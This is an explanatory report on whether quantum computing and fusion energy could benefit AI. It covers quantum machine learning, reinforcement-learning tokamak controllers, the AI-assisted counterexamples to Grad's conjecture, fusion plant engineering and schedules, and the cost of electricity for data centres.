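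Measurement also makes quantum circuits slow to train. A computer can calculate the gradients of all the weights in an ordinary network together, with about twice the computation needed to run the network once. Quantum circuits have no equally efficient method. If a circuit has a million settings and each gradient takes 10,000 runs to measure, one training step takes ten billion runs. *A Framework for Quantum Advantage* (2025) puts the speed of IBM's 156-qubit Heron processor at more than 250,000 circuit layers per second. At 250,000 layers per second, that training step would take about 11 hours even if the circuit had only one layer.

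Some quantum models avoid these problems. A fixed-feature model processes the data with a quantum circuit that doesn't change, and trains only a classical model on the results. Researchers have run one design on up to 108 neutral atoms, and it performed better as the number of atoms grew. But Acampora and colleagues report that no claimed advantage of either type of quantum model on standard data sets has held up in systematic comparisons with well-tuned classical models.

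In the strongest hardware result, *Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google used a 68-qubit processor to generate strings of 0s and 1s from patterns believed to be too hard for ordinary computers to reproduce. An ordinary computer can train the model efficiently, but producing new samples from it requires a quantum computer. This answers the objection that models that are hard to simulate must be impossible to train. However, Huang and colleagues designed the patterns for this demonstration, and nobody has shown a similar advantage for text or images.

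### Simulations as training data

A quantum computer might help AI most by simulating quantum systems, which is what it does best. Many properties of molecules and materials depend on how their electrons interact, and some of these interactions are very hard to calculate accurately on ordinary computers. A quantum computer could calculate the energies and forces for a set of examples, and an ordinary machine-learning model could learn to predict them for new molecules. The model could then search millions of candidates without using the quantum computer again.

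This route largely avoids the loading and readout problems, because the calculation needs only a short description of a molecule as input and only has to return a few numbers. For some simulations, the speed-up over known classical methods is also exponential. Spiropulu and Neven compare the quantum computer to a programmable laboratory that can provide data on conditions too difficult or expensive to create in an experiment.

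Acampora and colleagues set two conditions for quantum-computed training data to help AI. The quantum results must be more accurate than classical results that are practical to compute, and a model trained on a small number of them must do better than one trained on a large amount of classical data. In an early test, adjusting a general model of the forces between atoms with quantum-computed energies improved its predictions for some systems but not others. AI makes the first condition harder to meet, since neural networks are improving the classical calculations that quantum computers have to beat.

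Current quantum computers do not meet the first condition for molecular energies. A popular method uses the quantum computer to suggest important arrangements of electrons and an ordinary computer to calculate the energy from them. Its best-known experiment combined 77 qubits with the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. *Machine learning for sample-based quantum diagonalization* (Bonilla Vargas, 2026), a review of the method, reports that other researchers have since reproduced the experiment on a laptop and found a lower energy, which is more accurate because the method can overestimate the true energy but never underestimate it. Reinholdt and colleagues had already shown that even without noise, the method needs about ten times as many electron arrangements as a standard classical method on the same molecules.

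Simulating how molecules change over time may be more promising than calculating their lowest energy. Acampora and colleagues point to chemical reactions set off by light, where chemists want to predict the changes themselves. Spiropulu and Neven add that quantum simulations could help determine the shapes of molecules from magnetic resonance measurements. Google and the University of California, Berkeley, have tried this on small organic molecules. If it works for proteins, it could provide training data for programs such as AlphaFold.

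Acampora and colleagues expect the earliest successes from a related route, in which a quantum computer learns directly from quantum states in sensors or experiments. Researchers have proved that, for some of these tasks, it needs exponentially fewer examples than a computer that receives only ordinary measurements. But the sensor has to pass its quantum state to the computer without measuring it, which is still hard to engineer. The main users would be physicists, so the effect on AI in general would be small.

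Quantum computers seem most likely to first improve widely used AI systems by producing simulation data. Hardware companies plan to have processors with 100 to 200 logical qubits within about three to five years, although some valuable simulations need thousands. The first benefit would probably be a better model for chemistry or materials science, which would not make a language model better at writing code or designing experiments in other fields. To make AI in general cheaper or more capable, that model would have to identify a useful material for computer chips, a laboratory would have to make it, and a manufacturer would have to fit it into a production process that already works with other materials.

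## What AI does in fusion research

Fusion experiments are much scarcer than qubit measurements, which a laboratory can repeat thousands of times in a night. TCV, a tokamak at the Swiss university EPFL, can hold a plasma for up to three seconds and then needs 15 minutes to cool down and reset, according to DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control*. Even an eight-hour day without interruptions would give only about a minute and a half of plasma, and several research groups share the machine. Researchers therefore develop most AI methods for fusion in simulation or on records of old experiments. Some of these methods have since worked on real machines.

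### Teaching a controller to shape a plasma

A tokamak's control system adjusts the voltages on its magnet coils thousands of times a second to keep the plasma off the walls. Tall, narrow plasmas hold their heat better than round ones, but if they drift slightly up or down, the magnetic field pushes them further in the same direction. Engineers usually calculate the coil currents in advance and add separate controllers to correct the plasma's position, current and shape. The most common type is the PID controller, which responds to an error's present size, accumulated total and rate of change. This approach works well, but each new plasma shape takes a lot of design work.

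Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced these controllers with a single neural network. The researchers, from DeepMind and EPFL, trained it as follows:

1. They turned the goals of an experiment, such as a certain shape and current, into a reward that rises as the plasma comes closer to them.
2. A simulator calculated how the plasma would respond to each set of coil voltages. It worked out the currents in the coils and the metal vessel, and then the plasma shape for which magnetic force and pressure balance.
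3. Two networks learned from the results. The "actor" chose the voltages, and the "critic" estimated how much future reward each choice would bring. The critic could be large because it was needed only during training. The actor had to be small enough to answer within a ten-thousandth of a second.
4. The researchers varied the plasma's pressure and electrical resistance and added noise and delays to the simulated sensors, so that the actor would not depend on one exact version of the machine. They also ended a simulation early if the plasma entered conditions that the simulator was known to model badly. The actor learned to avoid those conditions.
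5. They copied the actor to TCV and ran it without further adjustment.

On the real machine, a conventional controller first created the plasma, and the network took over after about 0.09 seconds. It then set the voltages on all 19 coils 10,000 times a second. In a test that stretched the plasma, moved it by 10 centimetres and changed its current, the typical error in the position of the plasma's edge was 0.75 centimetres, within the goal of 2 centimetres. Another test used a plasma nearly twice as tall as it was wide. Without control, any vertical drift would have grown almost threefold every 0.7 milliseconds, enough time for the network to make about seven corrections.

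The network also held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 0.2 seconds, which nobody had done in TCV before. Degrave and colleagues think conventional methods could probably have done this too, but only after a lot of design work. With reinforcement learning, they had to change little more than the starting conditions and the reward. The main benefit was therefore that it saved engineers' time, which lets physicists try more plasma shapes, although it did not give them more hours on the machine.

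### Steering around an instability

Even when the plasma's edge is controlled, the nested magnetic surfaces that hold the plasma can break and let heat leak out. This is called a tearing instability, and it is the leading cause of disruptions, in which the tokamak suddenly loses its plasma. Physics simulations of tearing are too slow to use during an experiment, so in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a controller with a model that had learned from experimental data. For each possible action, the model predicted the plasma pressure and the likelihood of tearing ("tearability") 25 milliseconds later.

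The controller's reward R was

R = β if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise

where β is a standard measure of plasma pressure, T is the predicted tearability and k is the highest tearability that the researchers were willing to accept. Suppose β is 2.3 and k is 0.5. At a tearability of 0.4 the reward is 2.3, but at 0.6 it is −0.1. The controller therefore learns to raise the pressure, which fusion needs, but to stop before the predicted risk crosses the threshold.

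The researchers, most of them at Princeton, tested the controller on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. The controller could change the power of the heating beams and the plasma's triangularity (how closely its cross-section resembles a D). Ordinary software translated its choices into commands for individual beams and coils. In a comparison discharge under conventional control, tearing began after 2.6 seconds and the plasma disrupted half a second later. The AI controller kept the plasma stable to the planned end of the high-power phase both with k set to 0.5 and with k set to 0.7.

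The controller failed at the most cautious setting, k = 0.2. The prediction model could have forecast the instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption, and the controller tried to reduce the beam power. But the power was already at a minimum that the researchers had set for other reasons and left out of the training, so the controller could not lower it further. These results come from a handful of discharges, so they show that the method can work but not how often it would prevent a disruption.

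### Control on more machines

Researchers have since applied reinforcement learning to other control tasks. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to control DIII-D's 18 shaping coils directly from the magnetic sensors. The standard system must first calculate the plasma's shape from their readings. Training one controller took less than 24 hours on a small computing cluster, and the controllers reached their targets from the first discharge.

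The simulated plasmas used in training strongly affected how well the controllers worked on real ones. One early controller had trained on plasmas that cooled during each simulation. On a real plasma with stronger heating, it kept the centre in place but let the outer edge move much closer to the wall. Subbotin and colleagues then trained new controllers on plasmas whose temperature and pressure stayed constant within each simulation but varied widely between simulations. These controllers kept the shape within about 1.5 centimetres of the target and the centre within 1 centimetre, even when the heating changed.

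EXL-50U is a compact tokamak owned by the Chinese company ENN. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* that 95 of 251 recent discharges ended in disruptions, and that 77% of those disruptions happened because the plasma moved up or down out of control. The researchers used a reinforcement-learning controller to control the plasma's vertical position in more than ten discharges. In seven representative discharges, its average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres, about the same as the existing PID controller's, but it put less demand on the coils.

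Better control could also give physicists more usable experiments. If a controller had prevented every disruption caused by vertical movement in those 251 discharges, about 229 would have run without a disruption instead of 156, nearly 1.5 times as many. This is an upper limit on the gain in usable experiments, because some of those plasmas would have disrupted for other reasons and a disrupted discharge can still provide useful data. The tests on EXL-50U did not measure whether the AI controller reduces disruptions.

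Companies also want AI to handle the start of a discharge, when the plasma has to grow from a small ring that touches the inner wall. It then has to detach and become a diverted plasma, whose exhaust flows along magnetic field lines to a part of the vessel built to absorb it. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues at Next Step Fusion trained a controller for this phase in a simulation of EAST, a large Chinese tokamak (*Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, 2026). The company also took part in the 2025 experiments on DIII-D.

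Adishchev and colleagues added a large bonus for detaching the plasma from the wall, because their controller could otherwise have earned a good reward by leaving it there. In tests on 1,024 combinations of targets, the controller created a diverted plasma in 86% of cases and held it to the end of the 1.2-second simulation in 58%. It held the plasma to the end in about 73% of cases with low and medium plasma currents, but in only 28% with the highest currents. The researchers believe that the real machine could not reach many of the failed targets without extra heating. If they are right, planners could use the failures to identify experiments not to attempt.

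### Disruption forecasts and missing measurements

Even when a disruption in a tokamak is unavoidable, a warning can leave time to limit the damage, for example by injecting frozen pellets that cool the plasma evenly. On JET, a European tokamak that closed in 2023, a machine-learning predictor called APODIS caught about 98% of disruptions during the first campaigns with a new metal wall, on average about 0.4 seconds in advance. It raised false alarms in roughly 1% of discharges that did not disrupt. APODIS had been trained only on discharges from before engineers replaced the old carbon wall, so it worked despite at least one large change in the machine.

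False alarms matter because each one can end a good experiment. Xing and colleagues cite a survey in which improved ways of running JET cut the share of discharges that disrupted from about 15% to below 4%. At 4%, 1,000 discharges would include 40 disruptions. A predictor as good as APODIS would catch 39 of them and raise about 10 false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would raise 48, more than the number of real disruptions. The average warning time can also be misleading, since a few very fast disruptions may do most of the damage.

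Seo and colleagues' model could have predicted the tearing in the comparison discharge on DIII-D 200 milliseconds before it began, early enough to change the plasma instead of shutting it down. The researchers established this only afterwards. Their estimate covers individual discharges and does not give a false-alarm rate.

AI can also estimate measurements that instruments miss. One of the best ways to measure a plasma's temperature and density is to fire laser pulses into it and record the scattered light, but DIII-D's lasers fire only about 200 times a second and can miss events shorter than the gap between pulses. Princeton researchers built a program, Diag2Diag, that learns how the laser measurements relate to those from faster sensors and estimates what the laser system would have recorded in those gaps. In tests on recorded DIII-D data, its estimates supported an existing theory of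 how small magnetic disturbances prevent bursts of heat at the plasma's edge.

Such a program might let a future power plant use fewer sensors, which take up space and suffer radiation damage. But the program can only reconstruct what the other sensors measure indirectly. If a new kind of event affected only the missing measurement, the program would fill the gap with a normal-looking value.

### TORAX and the plans for SPARC

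Before a discharge, physicists choose how much fuel, heating and magnet current to use at each moment. Google DeepMind's TORAX, an open-source simulator released in 2024, lets them test these choices faster. It calculates how the magnetic field inside the plasma and the temperatures of the electrons and nuclei change over time. To save computation, it treats the plasma as nested layers and tracks only how conditions vary from the centre to the edge.

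The hardest part is estimating how quickly turbulence carries heat outwards. For this, TORAX can use QLKNN, a neural network trained to imitate a slower physics program. Researchers call such a network a surrogate model. It can make each simulation much faster, but it is reliable only for plasmas similar to those in its training data, and it inherits any errors in the program it imitates.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) wants to use TORAX for its SPARC tokamak. CFS's *With AI alliance, Google DeepMind and CFS take fusion to the next* describes three uses. Reinforcement learning could search for good ways to run SPARC before it starts. It could later become part of the control system, adjusting the machine to produce as much fusion power as possible within its limits. It could also steer the plasma's exhaust so that no part of the wall gets too hot.

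All three uses are still plans, and Google has a financial interest because it has invested in CFS. The first use seems the most likely to save time early on. SPARC's first discharges will be expensive, and a team that has already ruled out thousands of poor settings should need fewer of them. But a program that searches for the highest simulated performance can also find conditions where the simulator is wrong. The DeepMind and EPFL researchers handled this on TCV by ending simulations in which the physics became unreliable. Nobody yet knows what all those conditions are for SPARC, because it has never run.

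### Grad's conjecture

Until 2026, physicists did not know whether a basic assumption behind stellarators was mathematically sound. To hold a plasma steady, the magnetic force has to balance the plasma's tendency to expand at every point. In suitable units, the equations are

(∇ × **B**) × **B** = ∇p and ∇ · **B** = 0

where **B** is the magnetic field and p is the pressure. The pressure should be highest in the centre and fall smoothly from one ring-shaped surface to the next. Such solutions are well known for a perfectly symmetric ring. In 1967 the mathematician Harold Grad argued that smooth families of them were very unlikely to exist without some special symmetry. On some surfaces, the field lines close on themselves after a whole number of turns, and the equations can then require infinite currents unless the pressure there is constant. Stellarators are deliberately asymmetric, so designers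 had to rely on numerical approximations without knowing whether an exact solution existed.

Gómez-Serrano, Liehr and Taylor (2026), in *Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture*, proved that asymmetric solutions exist. They set up the problem in July 2026 and wrote a detailed plan of the proof, then used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to fill in technical details and write a version that the proof checker Lean could verify. In their solutions, the field is zero along the central axis of the plasma, and its lines go around the ring only the short way. The proof gives no explicit formula for the field.

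Later in the same month as that proof, *Analytic toroidal 3D MHD equilibria and steady Euler flows with invariant surfaces* (Landreman, 2026) presented two families of solutions with explicit formulas. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro found them, and Landreman, a physicist at the University of Maryland, checked every equation by hand.

A standard identity splits the magnetic force into two parts:

(∇ × **B**) × **B** = (**B** · ∇)**B** − ∇(|**B**|²/2)

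The first term on the right is the magnetic tension, which acts a little like the tension in a stretched rubber band. If the tension can be written as −∇Q for some function Q, then the pressure p = constant − Q − |**B**|²/2 balances the forces exactly. For one known symmetric field, the tension at (x, y, z) is (−x, −y, −4z), so Q = (x² + y² + 4z²)/2.

We can now stretch the whole field, including the arrows that represent its strength and direction, by a factor a in the x direction and a different factor b in the y direction. The point now at x used to be at x/a, where the x component of the tension was −x/a. Stretching multiplies this by a, which gives −x again. The same happens in the y direction, and nothing changes in the z direction. The tension therefore follows the same formula as before, so the forces still balance, but the ring is no longer symmetric.

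This check takes only a few lines, yet nobody had published such a solution in the 59 years since Grad's article. Landreman listed several open questions, and researchers at Google DeepMind, working with him, used teams of Gemini 4 agents to answer two of them in *Analytic non-axisymmetric 3D MHD equilibria without stellarator symmetry* (Issan, Citrin and colleagues, 2026). They gave the agents Landreman's article and the list of questions, and promising candidates appeared within hours. The researchers then rederived every result themselves. A month later they published a follow-up, *Non-axisymmetric MHD equilibria with an arbitrary number of field periods* (Issan, José and colleagues, 2026).

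| Work | AI's part | Explicit formula | Identical segments around the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, September | Filled in details of a human plan, wrote the Lean code | No | Any sufficiently large number |
| Landreman, September | Found the solutions | Yes | 2 |
| Issan and colleagues, October | Extended Landreman's solutions to less symmetric shapes | Yes | 2 |
| Issan and colleagues, November | Helped find solutions for more segments | Yes | Any number |

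*Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture of any knot type* (2026) extends the refutation to knotted plasmas. For fusion engineers, the formulas are mainly useful for testing the large programs that stellarator designers depend on. These programs solve the equations approximately, and designers can now compare their output with an exact answer. The October solutions can be used to test parts of the programs that more symmetric examples leave unused. The November solutions matter because most stellarators have at least three identical segments. For example, Wendelstein 7-X in Germany has five.

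None of these results is a design for a reactor. Issan and colleagues proved that all three of their November families are unstable, because parts of the plasma can swap places without requiring energy. The work is theoretical so far, although Landreman also confirmed that numerical solutions match the formulas. It is still the clearest case in fusion of AI shortening a research task, since the agents found candidates within hours. But more reliable design software removes only one source of delay in building a stellarator.

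### Laser fusion

A laser fusion shot lasts billionths of a second, which is too short to control the plasma, so researchers make all the decisions beforehand. The National Ignition Facility can attempt only a limited number of high-energy shots a year, and tiny flaws in a fuel capsule can ruin one. Before the successful shot of December 2022, researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which runs the facility, used machine learning to estimate its chances. They trained a neural network on a large set of simulations and used results from earlier shots to estimate how much real experiments vary. They put the new design's chance of net energy gain at more than 70%.

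The prediction was correct, but one success is weak evidence that the percentage was right. The success would also have been consistent with a prediction of 50% or 95%. A fair test would compare predictions with results over many shots. If the method passes, researchers could save a lot of time by reserving the laser for designs that are likely to work.

Stronger evidence comes from a smaller laser, the University of Rochester's OMEGA, which can fire several times a day. Physicists there used a statistical model to correct their simulations with data from earlier shots. In 2019 they reported that targets and laser pulses designed with this model had tripled the fusion yield. The model was much simpler than today's AI, but the improvement was measured in real experiments. Livermore has since built language-model agents that turn a designer's instructions into thousands of simulations of possible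 capsules. So far this speeds up the search for designs, but only new shots can show whether the designs are better.

### Learning for a machine with little data

AI control would matter most for ITER and SPARC, but neither machine has produced any data. Seo and colleagues warn that even a few disruptions could permanently damage the parts of ITER that face the plasma, so researchers cannot rely on trial and error there. A predictor that needs hundreds of examples of disruptions would have to be trained on data from another source.

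One option is to train the predictor on data from existing tokamaks. *Experiment-free disruption prediction for new devices enabled by synthetic diagnostic data augmentation* (2026) describes several versions of this idea and proposes simulating sensor data for the new machine, so that a predictor could start work without having seen a disruption there. Another approach looks for departures from normal behaviour. It learns mainly from discharges that went well, so it can begin with the first discharge on a new machine and improve as more data arrive. Both approaches assume that the warning signs of a disruption are similar on different machines, even if the sensors and plasma size differ.

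Simulation is the main option for control. In *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, Choi, Nam and Seo (2026) used the TORAX simulator to train a controller for a plasma the size of ITER's. Every half-second, it adjusts the plasma's current, beam power and height to reach targets for the stored energy and the safety factor, which describes how tightly the magnetic field lines twist. The controller kept working without retraining when the researchers simultaneously changed the model of heat loss, the conditions at the plasma's edge, the density and the share of beam power that the plasma absorbs.

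This is a harder test than repeating the training conditions, because the controller could not have memorised the right settings. But the new conditions came from the same simulator, which leaves out the delays of real coils and heating systems. A second test shows that a controller like this still needs reliable sensors. When Choi and colleagues added an error to the measured stored energy, the controller moved the measured value back towards its target, as a feedback controller should, and this left the true energy wrong by about the size of the error.

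Small steps on a real machine may be the most practical approach. In *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) studied how to shut down a plasma safely, because disruptions are common during shutdown. They combined simple physics with a neural network so that the network had less to learn. The model needed only 311 discharges for training, five of them high-performance. They then used it to plan a safe shutdown for a plasma with 20% more current than usual, and the plan worked on TCV.

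ITER's operators could do something similar by starting with weak plasmas, retraining the model and raising the power in stages. But the most important change comes at the end, when the plasma mostly heats itself. Existing tokamaks heat their plasmas mostly from outside. A fifth of the energy from deuterium-tritium fusion stays in the plasma, so at ITER's goal of Q = 10, the plasma would heat itself with twice the power that the operators supply. Changing the beam power would then have a much weaker effect than in the data used to train today's controllers. ITER is scheduled to run for five years before it uses deuterium-tritium fuel. That is long enough to learn how the magnets, sensors and ordinary plasmas behave, but it will provide almost no data on a plasma that mostly heats itself. SPARC may provide some sooner, if it works as planned.

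## From fusion advances to power for AI

Reinforcement learning can help a tokamak confine its plasma, but AI developers benefit only if this leads to a working fusion power plant whose electricity lets them run more computing. Much of the work needed to get there has little to do with controlling plasma.

### What a power plant needs besides a good plasma

A power plant needs a Q well above 1. Suppose a plant turns 40% of its heat into electricity, and its heating systems deliver 40% of the electricity they draw to the plasma. If the heating power is P, the plasma gives off (Q + 1) × P as heat. The plant can power its own heating systems only when

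0.4 × (Q + 1) × P > P / 0.4, or Q > 5.25

ITER's goal of Q = 10 means 500 megawatts (MW) of fusion power from 50 MW of heating. On the same assumptions, a plant with that plasma would generate 220 MW of electricity and use 125 MW of it for heating. The remaining 95 MW would have to run the magnets, pumps and refrigerators before any reached customers. ITER itself has no turbines and will not generate electricity.

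CFS designed SPARC for a Q above 10, so Q could still exceed 1 if the plasma performed much worse than predicted. Shankland describes two ways to reach a Q above 1. Operators can run the magnets at their full strength of 12.2 tesla with an ordinary plasma, or use a weaker field with a plasma whose edge holds heat better.

SPARC will leave some problems unsolved for ARC, the power plant CFS plans to build next. ARC would run in 15-minute pulses with one-minute breaks, according to a summary on Slashdot, while SPARC can't remove heat for that long. A presentation by CFS's chief executive (Mumgaard, 2025) lists the plasma's exhaust heat among the problems for which data are missing or existing solutions don't scale well to ARC.

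Neutrons also damage the reactor's structure. When deuterium and tritium fuse, a neutron carries away about 80% of the energy and passes straight through the magnetic field because it has no electric charge. The neutrons provide most of the plant's useful heat by heating the surrounding structure, but they also knock atoms out of place and create helium inside the metal, which can make it brittle. Fission reactors can't reproduce this damage well because most of their neutrons have much less energy. Europe is building a dedicated neutron source, IFMIF-DONES, near Granada in Spain to test materials.

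These tests are slow. If a part has to survive five years in a power plant, testing it at the same neutron intensity takes five years. A source three times as intense would need only 20 months, but the damage might differ because displaced atoms would have less time to move back. AI can help choose which alloys to test and predict how the damage will develop, but someone still has to check the predictions against metal that has been exposed to neutrons.

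Finally, a plant has to make its own tritium. Slashdot gives ARC's expected fusion power as about 1.13 gigawatts (GW), with a range of 0.9 to 1.3 GW. At that power, ARC would burn roughly 60 kilograms of tritium in a year of nearly continuous operation. The world's civilian stock is only a few tens of kilograms, and about 5% of it decays every year. A fusion plant would surround the plasma with lithium, which produces tritium when neutrons hit it. Some neutrons escape or hit something else, so the plant also needs a material such as beryllium or lead that releases extra ones.

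No one has yet shown that a fusion plant can replace all the tritium it burns. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *SPARC progress, DOE Milestone approvals reflect CFS power plant maturity* calls this demonstration a critical part of the company's plan. CFS will test its technology at LIBRTI, a new British facility for tritium experiments. Even a successful plant might produce only a small surplus, which would limit how quickly new plants could start up. If ARC made 5% more tritium than it burned, it would gain about 3 kilograms a year.

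### Licences, money and construction

Licensing may be easier for fusion than for fission because US regulators treat fusion machines more like particle accelerators than nuclear reactors (Paleja, 2026, *US company gets approval to build the world's first fusion power plant*). In June 2026, Washington State granted the company Helion two licences to construct the generator building for its Orion plant. CFS still needs a zoning permit and a grid connection for ARC.

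Money is a bigger obstacle. CFS has raised about $4 billion, and the $1 billion from its latest round will go entirely to ARC. That won't fully pay for the plant, which CFS expects to cost billions of dollars but not tens of billions, according to the industry website Fusion Energy Base. The estimate is rough because ARC has only a "preconceptual" design. A panel of 14 independent experts has reviewed this design for the US Department of Energy, but detailed engineering comes later.

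Construction is hard to speed up. On 25 and 26 November 2026, a crew at ITER lowered the seventh of the tokamak's nine main modules into place. With its lifting gear, the load weighed about 1,400 tonnes, and at the tightest point it had less than 5 centimetres of clearance on each side. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that the operation took about 24 hours and more than 100 people. Once the last two modules are in place, the crew has to align all nine and weld them into a single sealed chamber.

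### Target dates and delays

Most fusion projects have missed their early targets.

| Project | Milestone | Earlier target | Current target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | First plasma | 2025 | 2027 |
| ARC | Electricity to the grid | Early 2030s | Early 2030s |
| ITER | First operation | 2016, then 2019, 2020 and 2025 | 2034 |
| ITER | Deuterium-tritium fuel | 2035 | 2039 |
| Helion's Polaris | Net electricity | 2024 | Goal replaced by "electricity from fusion" |
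| Helion's Orion | Full 50 MW | 2028 | 2029 or 2030 at the earliest |

SPARC's original date comes from Nuclear News' *A closer look at SPARC's burning plasma ambitions* (2020). In 2025 the construction magazine ENR reported that SPARC was about 65% complete, and a year later CFS put it at almost 80%. At that pace construction would last until late 2027, although the company expects to finish in the first half of that year. These percentages are imprecise, and the final steps may go faster or slower than the earlier ones.

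If SPARC starts in 2027, it will have taken about seven years from 2020 instead of five. If ARC's remaining schedule lengthened by the same proportion, a plant planned for 2032 would start in about 2034. That would be a good record for a new kind of power station, and much better than ITER's.

ITER's target for full magnetic energy has slipped about three years, from 2033 to 2036, according to ITER Organization's *Summary of Presentation by Pietro Barabaschi, ITER Director-General* (2024). The nine-year slip in the start of operations, from 2025 to 2034, overstates the delay because the 2025 plan was for a brief test of an incomplete machine, while the new plan starts with a more complete one. Assembly is now about six months ahead of the new schedule.

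The ITER Organization blames the delay on the pandemic, parts that were harder to make than expected, poor quality control and over-optimistic planning. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* adds that cooling pipes cracked and that the French regulator briefly halted assembly over concerns about radiation shielding. A better plasma controller would have prevented none of these problems. AI might have helped to spot defects or unrealistic plans, but workers would still have had to repair the parts.

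Helion has the most ambitious schedule but explains it the least clearly. The company wants to recover electricity directly from the plasma's push against the magnetic field, without turbines. It now says Orion will begin "initial operations" in 2028, but it doesn't define the term. *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that the company's public affairs director has ruled out full power that year.

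Some physicists doubt that Helion's approach can work. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably would not produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses. Karl Lackner questioned whether the fuel's nuclei can stay much hotter than its electrons, as Helion's design requires. Helion replies that it can recover energy more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and can do so before the nuclei cool. A published measurement of net electricity would be the most convincing reply, but Helion has dropped net electricity as a stated goal for Polaris.

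### How much time could AI save?

| Step | What AI can shorten | What sets the remaining pace |
|---|---|---|
| Net energy gain | Planning discharges, avoiding disruptions | Finishing the machine and raising its power in stages |
| Materials | Choosing alloys, predicting damage | Exposing samples to neutrons |
| Tritium | Designing the lithium layer | Testing it with neutrons and recovering the fuel |
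| Licensing | Preparing and checking documents | Official decisions and public hearings |
| Construction | Detailed design, scheduling, inspection | Making, lifting and welding the parts |

Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of the overall effect. Suppose a company needs twelve years to design and build a plant, and spends three of them on design, simulation and paperwork. If AI did that work instantly, the project would still take nine years, a speed-up by a factor of only 1.33.

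AI would save much more time if it made a whole machine unnecessary. A company that planned to build two test machines might learn enough from the first and from simulations to skip the second, which could save most of a decade. Nuclear News' *CFS working with NVIDIA, Siemens on SPARC digital twin* (2026) reports that the three companies are working on a detailed computer model of SPARC, called a "digital twin". Such a model could help CFS apply SPARC's results to ARC. But it will be least reliable for conditions that no machine has yet produced, which are the conditions a second test machine would explore.

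### What cheaper electricity would save

If fusion plants work, they could help AI by making electricity cheaper. The saving would be small, because electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. The research organisation Epoch AI modelled a large AI data centre and estimated its total cost at $8.5 million a year per megawatt of computing equipment, including the servers, which are by far the most expensive part.

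*Terrestrial Data Center Energy Cost*, an online forecast, puts the price that AI data centres pay for electricity in 2026 at 6.5 to 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, a megawatt used continuously for a year (8.76 million kilowatt-hours) costs about $570,000 to $790,000, or about 7% to 9% of the total. Cooling would raise this share somewhat, and servers that don't always run at full power would lower it.

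If we round electricity's share of the cost of computing up to 10%, free electricity would cut that cost by 10%. A company with a fixed budget could then buy 1/0.9 = 1.11 times as much computing, or about 1.05 times as much if the price of electricity only halved. These are one-time gains, and fusion is unlikely to deliver even the smaller one soon because, although its fuel may be cheap, customers also have to pay for the plant.

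Electricity's share of the cost could rise if chips became much cheaper. If electricity stayed at $0.7 million a year and every other cost in Epoch AI's estimate halved, electricity's share would rise from about 8% to 15%. Cheap power would then matter more, although electricity would still be a minor cost.

### When there isn't enough power

Electricity can limit how much computing a data centre does, even though it is a small share of the cost. If the local grid can supply only half of what a company needs, the company can run only about half of its servers, almost regardless of the price per kilowatt-hour.

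Epoch AI's estimate also shows how much companies should be willing to pay to avoid delays in getting power. Apart from electricity, a megawatt of data centre capacity costs about $7.8 million a year, or $650,000 a month, and most of that cost continues while the servers sit idle. Paying double for electricity adds about $700,000 a year. A company ready to switch on its servers would therefore do better to pay double for a whole year than to wait five weeks for cheap power. Fusion could likewise be useful to AI developers even if it were expensive, as long as it was available when other sources were not.

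AI's demand for power is growing fast from a modest base. Our World in Data reports an International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, up from about 270 in 2020. The 2025 figure is about 1.5% of the world's electricity and covers all data centres, most of which do work other than AI. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* puts AI's share at about 0.5%. Epoch AI uses a different measure, estimating that running all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would take about 30 GW, including power for cooling and other equipment.

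The world could supply this much electricity, but the data centres are concentrated on a few grids and are getting larger. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Five more years at that rate would multiply the record by 64, but growth would probably run into limits on power, money or chips well before then.

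Grids expand much more slowly. In 2025 the IEA estimated that a new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and that about a fifth of planned data-centre projects were at risk of delay. Efficiency gains from better buildings may also help less than they used to. For years companies could save power by moving their computing from inefficient server rooms to large modern data centres, but Mytton points out in *AI data center energy in 2026* that AI developers already use these.

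AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI, so a fixed supply of power can run about 1.4 times as much computing on chips that are a year newer. Each year's gain is larger than the gain free electricity would bring, but demand for computing has grown even faster than efficiency.

A fusion plant could therefore be valuable to a company that is short of power. But ARC's 400 MW would supply less than half of the one-gigawatt data centre in Epoch AI's model, and it would take 75 such plants to supply the 30 GW for all AI chips sold as of 2025.

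### Gas, solar, batteries and fission

AI companies need this power in the next few years, so they are turning to sources that already work. Gas generators can run day and night, and a company can put them next to a data centre without waiting for a new transmission line. Their main drawbacks are emissions, fuel costs and the wait for turbines. *Terrestrial Data Center Energy Cost* projects that on-site gas and new grid capacity will gradually ease the shortage, with electricity prices peaking at about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour between 2028 and 2030.

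Developers can also build solar farms quickly, often within a year or two of getting permits and a grid connection. But supplying a data centre with solar power alone takes a lot of equipment. In a sunny place, panels produce on average about a quarter of their maximum output, so a constant 100 MW requires about 400 MW of panels. Covering 14 hours without useful sunlight also requires 1,400 megawatt-hours of batteries, and a cloudy week would still require backup. Developers can add panels and batteries in stages, though, whereas a fusion plant produces no power until it is finished.

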